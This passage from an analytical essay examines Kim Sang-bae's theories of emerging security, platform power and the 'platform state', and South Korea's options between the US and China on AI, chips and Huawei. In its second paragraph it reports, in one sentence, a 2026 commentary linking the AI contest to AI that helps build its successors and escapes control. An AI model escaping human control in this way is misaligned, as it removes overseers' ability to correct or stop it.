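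This supports Kim's view that AI would become a matter between states. It also supports half of a forecast from the 2024 lecture, that Trump would regulate technology companies loosely at home while taking a hard line on China. The loose regulation is clear from Trump's remarks, but the hard line is less evident in a meeting where he claimed to share China's position. American officials had, however, discussed curbs on Chinese AI models only two months earlier.

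The meeting fits less well with an account in which governments build up threats to justify acting against a rival. The American president played down the need for new rules, and the danger discussed could arise without either country inflicting it on the other. In December, Lee Hong-gyu (2026) wrote in *AI 경쟁의 새 전선 '통제력 확보'* ("Securing Control, the New Front in AI Competition") that the contest was moving beyond who releases the better model first, a change he linked to AI that helps develop its own successors and escapes control. Kim had allowed for such a danger in his 2023 keynote, where he said that the source of an emerging threat need not be human and gave computer viruses as an example.

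### Real and asserted dangers

Kim calls the exaggeration of threats hyper-securitisation, and his examples are the rumours that spread during the pandemic and after the Fukushima nuclear accident. But he gives no method for recognising it. He says that it is hard to establish objectively whether such claims are true, and that after a cyber attack the story of who did it matters because proof is so hard to obtain. Tang (2020), in *Huawei Versus the United States?*, asks whether Washington was defending itself against a security threat or pursuing something else. Kim's concepts help describe both possibilities, but choosing between them requires evidence about the equipment and about the intentions of the Chinese and American governments.

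It is also hard to think of a case that would count against the theory. If an issue grows from small incidents into a dispute between states, that counts as emergence. If the states' rivalry comes first, that counts as feedback, and if nothing happens, the issue has not yet reached the threshold. Kim gives no figures for the thresholds, so an analyst can usually locate them only afterwards. The theory would be weakened if issues with many incidents and many links regularly stayed out of international politics while issues with few became major disputes. Rivalry alone would then explain the outcome, and the steps would add nothing. The Huawei case, where rivalry seems to have come first, is slight evidence for that explanation.

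In the keynote, Kim says that a technology's security dangers often lie in the future, so a government that waits for proof may not get it until the damage is done. In the December 2022 essay, he adds that a supply-chain problem is not by nature a national security problem but can become one under particular conditions. An analyst can therefore investigate those conditions instead of relying only on a government's word. Kim also recommends resilience, the ability to return to normal after a failure, along with prevention. This advice is useful even when nobody can settle the facts, because a phone company that can quickly replace a supplier's equipment is safer whether or not the equipment has a back door.

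This works well for reserve stocks and backup systems. It helps less in deciding whether to ban a particular company before anyone has shown that it did harm, which is the decision Washington pressed on its allies.

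## Power, the platform state and South Korea's choices

South Korea was one of the allies that had to decide about Huawei. Such a country's freedom depends partly on where power comes from. Power (권력) is the last of the three terms in the subtitle of Kim's book.

In the December 2024 lecture, Kim listed five changes in world politics that he connects with the spread of AI. One is a shift from resource power, meaning what a state owns, to network power. Another is a shift from the nation state, which rules a territory and deals with other states as a single unit, to the network state, which works through companies, other governments and international bodies and gets much of its influence from coordinating them. The other three are the rise of emerging security, a possible end to the American era, and a world order in which states are no longer the only members that matter.

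This theory is encouraging for a middle power. South Korea can't match the United States or China in soldiers, researchers or investment, but it might hold a position that both need, as the Netherlands does through ASML. "Shift" is probably too strong a word, though, because network power still depends on resources. Such positions are expensive to keep, and a chip-equipment maker that stopped spending on research would soon lose its place.

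### From networks to platforms

In his 2023 essay, Kim wrote that South Korea's strategy over roughly the previous decade had taken the cooperative mood of globalisation for granted. The country had looked for niches (틈새) and for solidarity (연대) with other countries. Kim had come to think this network model left out too much conflict, because states had turned inward and were treating one another's gains as their own losses. He therefore replaced it with a platform model, in which the platform's owner makes the rules.

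Kim calls the owner's advantage "platform power." The owner can exercise it across borders without military force, because it makes decisions in one place for users around the world. If a company in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen censors a keyword or bans a group of users, the decision takes effect worldwide.

Kim says that economists and management scholars usually treat the state and the platform company as opponents, since the state tries to limit the company's monopoly. He argues that they have also come to need each other. After the 2008 financial crisis and again in the pandemic, governments rescued failing companies, propped up demand and took a direct part in markets. A platform company that cooperates with its government can expect support abroad, privileged access to data and customers at home, and less risk of punitive regulation. The government gains influence over a company that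 operates in many other countries. Kim calls the complex that state and company form a "platform state" (플랫폼 국가). The idea fills a gap in his account of Wintelism, where it was never clear how far Microsoft's power was also the US government's.

Kim takes much of his theory from Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler, of the universities of Sussex and Manchester. Rolf and Schindler (2023) argue in *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism* that platforms have concentrated business power in the United States and China at a time when states are directing their economies more actively. Both governments can therefore use platforms for their own geopolitical and economic ends. Kim adopts the term "state platform capitalism" and relies on the article for his claim that geopolitics, as well as economics, shapes how the two governments regulate platforms. He adds the question of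 what a middle power should do in response. Rolf and Schindler (2025) restate their argument at greater length in *State Platform Capitalism*, and describe state intervention and the growth of platforms as increasingly symbiotic.

The American and Chinese versions of the platform state differ in how the state, the companies and their sources of finance are related. According to Kim, the United States regulates its platforms fairly loosely at home, where private venture capital and financial markets fund them, but increasingly intervenes in politics abroad on their behalf. China regulates its platforms strictly at home but lets them expand commercially abroad, with help from state-backed finance and public-private partnerships.

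The United States and China both try to draw other countries into their systems, which Kim calls "inter-platform politics". China does so through the Belt and Road programme and its digital branch, the Digital Silk Road, which finances networks and brings in Chinese hardware and software. The United States offers a common platform of values and rules on which allies can build their own security and technology projects. In Kim's view, each wants other countries' economies tied to its own, so neither aims at self-sufficiency.

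The disputes of July 2026 over open models show that the government and companies in a platform state can disagree, since Nvidia and the Chinese developers were each at odds with curbs that their own governments were considering. Kim can allow for this because he describes companies that cooperate in return for benefits and might refuse when the benefits are too small. But if state and company act together only when it suits both, the concept needs an explanation of when that happens, and the 2023 essay doesn't give one.

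Lee Seung-joo, a political scientist at Chung-Ang University, makes a more cautious claim in *열린 국익과 한국의 플랫폼 전략* ("Open National Interest and South Korea's Platform Strategy"). He too describes a contest between pairs of "company plus state", but he sees companies as the main competitors, while governments compete to establish a world order that suits them. This view is easier to reconcile with Nvidia's behaviour, because a government can serve a company's interests without controlling it.

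Kim uses "platform state" to mean a partnership between a state and the companies that own platforms, whereas some other writers use it to mean that the state itself is the platform. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Angela Zhang and Alex Yang compare the Chinese government to a company such as Apple or Nvidia, which sets standards and governs an ecosystem where private firms compete fiercely. *From Developmental State to Platform State*, a research note on South Korea's AI policy, uses the term for a government that supplies digital infrastructure, data and standards.

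### Kim's advice to South Korea

The 2023 essay contains little practical advice. Kim complained that South Korea's government and industry were both focused on the domestic market, and asked them to think harder about platform power. In the 2024 lecture he gave a fuller programme, which he called digital statecraft (디지털 국가책략), a state's deliberate use of technology, rules and alliances to pursue its interests in the digital field.

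Kim's programme starts with domestic technology. He expects open ecosystems to give way to closed ones under a few owners, so he wants South Korea to have its own platforms and Korean-language AI trained on local data. He thinks the country has a good basis for this because it has its own word processor, its own search engine, which he says only four countries have, a strong chip industry, and companies able to build large AI models. He ranks it sixth in the world for AI technology, but says it makes little use of AI and loses skilled people to other countries. He calls AI a "game of scale" (규모의 게임) that South Korea cannot win with its own capacity alone, so he also turns to diplomacy.

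*Brokerage* (중개외교) means working between rival camps. Kim's example is the division between closed and open AI developers. Korean companies could build applications that draw on both and look for gaps between different countries' interests.

*Coalition diplomacy* (연대외교) means gathering supporters, including developing countries. Many governments worry about depending on a few foreign AI companies, and speakers of smaller languages worry that the leading models work poorly for them. South Korea has faced both problems, so it could speak for these countries and help them build models in their own languages.

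Kim also proposes *norm diplomacy* (규범외교), in which South Korea would suggest rules that both Western and non-Western countries could accept. These would balance regulation with innovation and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. He suggests that South Korea host international conferences and promote a vision of "AI peace" that goes further than AI security.

This programme brings back niches and solidarity, which Kim had associated in 2023 with the old, overly cooperative network strategy. Brokerage depends on niches, and coalition diplomacy is a form of solidarity, so his view of the problem had changed more than his proposed solution. He adds an emphasis on domestic AI and platforms, which makes sense if platform owners are likely to restrict access. The general idea of a middle power looking for niches predates the 2022 book, but its application to closed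 and open AI dates from 2024.

### The Huawei choice

In the lecture, Kim said South Korea had learned from the Huawei affair that buying 5G equipment could be a diplomatic and security decision as well as a technical one. He asked what the country should do if a similar challenge arose, perhaps as an "AI affair".

The South Korean government let the country's three mobile operators decide whether to use Huawei's 5G equipment, and only LG Uplus did. This avoided an open break with either power, so South Korea had some freedom to choose as a buyer. It had much less as a seller, because Korean chipmakers depend on American technology and the United States can punish foreign companies that supply a firm it has sanctioned. Moon and Yeon, in *Clashes of Techno Statecraft*, note that Washington stopped chip sales to Huawei in 2020 with South Korean and Taiwanese cooperation.

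Brokerage therefore worked where South Korea could delay a decision or leave it to companies, and failed where the United States controlled something Korean companies needed. Kim's idea of network power explains this better than his advice does. A country between two powers has little influence as a broker if one of them can withhold what its companies need.

Moon and Yeon call South Korea's position a "sandwich dilemma". China accounted for almost a quarter of the country's trade when they wrote, and China and Hong Kong together took nearly 60 percent of its chip exports in 2021. Samsung made 40 percent of its NAND flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones, at its plant in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large Korean chipmaker, made half of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. Moon and Yeon also point out that profits from China helped pay for the factories Korean companies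 were building in the United States.

Moon and Yeon describe a South Korean response with two tracks. Under President Yoon Suk-yeol, the government moved closer to Washington, joined talks on the "Chip 4" group with the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and chose twelve strategic technologies for support. It raised the tax credit for large chipmakers' investment from 8 to 15 percent. Meanwhile, it let companies "muddle through" by investing in America without giving up the Chinese market. Moon and Yeon think the real solution is international rules to restrain this kind of state intervention, perhaps through a round of technology talks at the World Trade Organization.

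That last proposal resembles Kim's norm diplomacy, but their account of South Korea's conduct is less flattering than his picture of the country as a broker. The government had chosen a side, and the companies were limiting the damage. American chip subsidies made even that difficult, because they came with limits on investment in China and an obligation to share some of the profits.

A Korea Times roundtable in October 2026 discussed the same issues in relation to AI. In *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*, Nam (2026) reports that Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, wanted South Korea to cooperate with China on consumer AI but not on technology with military uses or on the most advanced systems. He thought Seoul should first consult the White House so that this cooperation would not break American export controls.

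Under this approach, South Korea acts as a broker only with Washington's permission. This protects Korean companies from sanctions, but it also lets Washington decide how large South Korea's niche is. Kim Sung-han relied on the American principle of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on only a few technologies. In the 2024 lecture, Kim Sang-bae had predicted a larger yard and a higher fence under President Trump. If he was right, South Korea will have less and less to discuss with Washington.

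Other participants stressed the drawbacks of following Washington too closely. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cyber security, expected Korean companies to gain from American efforts to shut China out of supply chains, but warned of Chinese retaliation like that over THAAD, an American missile-defence system stationed in South Korea. Lee Jun-seok, a member of parliament, said Chinese AI models had an overwhelming cost advantage, especially in *inference*, which means running a model after it has been trained.

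### Home-grown AI in late 2026

Lim estimated that the United States had 50 percent of the world's ability to develop the most advanced AI models, China 40 percent and all other countries 10 percent, with several claiming third place. These are one expert's round numbers, but they suggest that ranking third or sixth means little when two countries are so far ahead.

South Korea's planned AI investment is also small compared with that of the United States. In the lecture, Kim cited a September 2024 plan under which South Korea's private sector would invest 65 trillion won (about 46 billion dollars at the time) in AI between 2024 and 2027. Private investors in the United States had invested more than that in 2021 alone. The plan also included a national computing centre, a fifteenfold increase in advanced graphics processors and support for Korean AI chips.

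In July, Kim Seon-min (2026) reported in *'미중 AI 패권전쟁' 불붙었다* ("The 'US–China AI Hegemony War' Flares Up") that Korean AI companies still relied heavily on American graphics processors and cloud services. About 90 percent of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and China. The experts in the report thought South Korea could not soon supply every layer of AI on its own, from chips to models, and advised it to invest where it could compete and to buy from more suppliers.

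A Korean model can be useful without being the best in the world, because it would make South Korea less dependent on foreign model developers. If China restricted access to its models, Korean companies that had built products on them would have to find replacements and rebuild their systems, and a domestic model would make this cheaper. It would offer much less protection against US restrictions, because it would probably run on American chips.

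Brokering between closed and open developers has also become harder since Kim proposed it. In December 2024, a Korean company that wanted an open model could choose Meta's and stay out of the US dispute with China. The best open models are now Chinese, so choosing between closed and open largely means choosing between the United States and China. Kim's suggestion that South Korea concentrate on applications has lasted better. The roundtable participants named manufacturing and knowledge of particular industries as the country's likely strengths, and a company can build factory software on whichever model is available.

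South Korea's strongest position is in memory chips. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* reports record semiconductor exports of 173.4 billion dollars in 2025, up 22 percent in a year, and attributes the rise to demand for AI memory that only South Korea can supply on a large scale. In Kim's theory this is the clearest form of network power, since American AI chips need Korean memory. Yet in the lecture he mentions chips mainly in a list of national strengths, and builds his programme around models, platforms and diplomacy.

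Kim may have had good reason to be cautious. Chips made up nearly a quarter of South Korea's $709.7 billion of exports in 2025, so withholding them would hurt the country immediately, and its memory makers need American equipment and software. South Korea can better use their position to bargain for exemptions and a steady supply of processors than to make open threats. Their memory chips still give it more bargaining power than a language model that other countries can do without.

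### Reviews and later uses

Signed reviews, prizes and official selections for the book are hard to find, so its reception has to be judged mainly from later work. The clearest use is in the 2023 essay, where Kim himself cites the book once.

Some Korean work covers similar ground, though the book may not have influenced it. *디지털 국가책략의 개념화* ("Conceptualising Digital Statecraft"), an article in a Seoul National University journal, divides digital statecraft into understanding how the times are changing, building national strength and using relationships with others. For South Korea, it recommends more AI capacity of its own and a new strategic position between the United States and China. This is close to the programme in Kim's lecture. It also distinguishes statecraft from ordinary strategy, which it describes as too concerned with individual bargains and not enough with shaping a new international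 order.

The most useful criticism is of the field as a whole and comes from a 2024 survey by Lee Seung-wook, a geographer at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, who does not name Kim. Lee counted 416 articles since 2002 in the Korean citation index with "geopolitics" as a keyword. He found that most still treated geography as a fixed fate and asked what strategy the state should adopt. Even scholars who claimed to study geopolitics critically tended to end with advice to the government. The journal with the most such articles was *국가전략* ("National Strategy"), where Kim published the longer version of his argument about platforms in 2023.

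Lee's complaint about fixed geography doesn't fit Kim well. Kim's complex geopolitics covers much more than physical geography, and platform power matters to him because it isn't confined to territory. Lee also objects that mainstream writers treat the American alliance as a constant, but this applies less to Kim, who discussed in the lecture how Trump's transactional view of alliances might affect South Korea's relations with both powers.

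The complaint about state strategy does apply. Kim's 2023 essay and his 2024 lecture both end with what South Korea should do, as though the country had one interest. Lee wants researchers to ask instead how geopolitical conflict affects people's daily lives, and how their resistance might change the order that governments take for granted. One could reply that a government facing American and Chinese demands needs advice, and that Kim never set out to study everyday life. But even as advice, his programme leaves out a conflict inside South Korea. A start-up that depends on cheap Chinese models and a chipmaker that depends on American equipment would want their government to strike different bargains.
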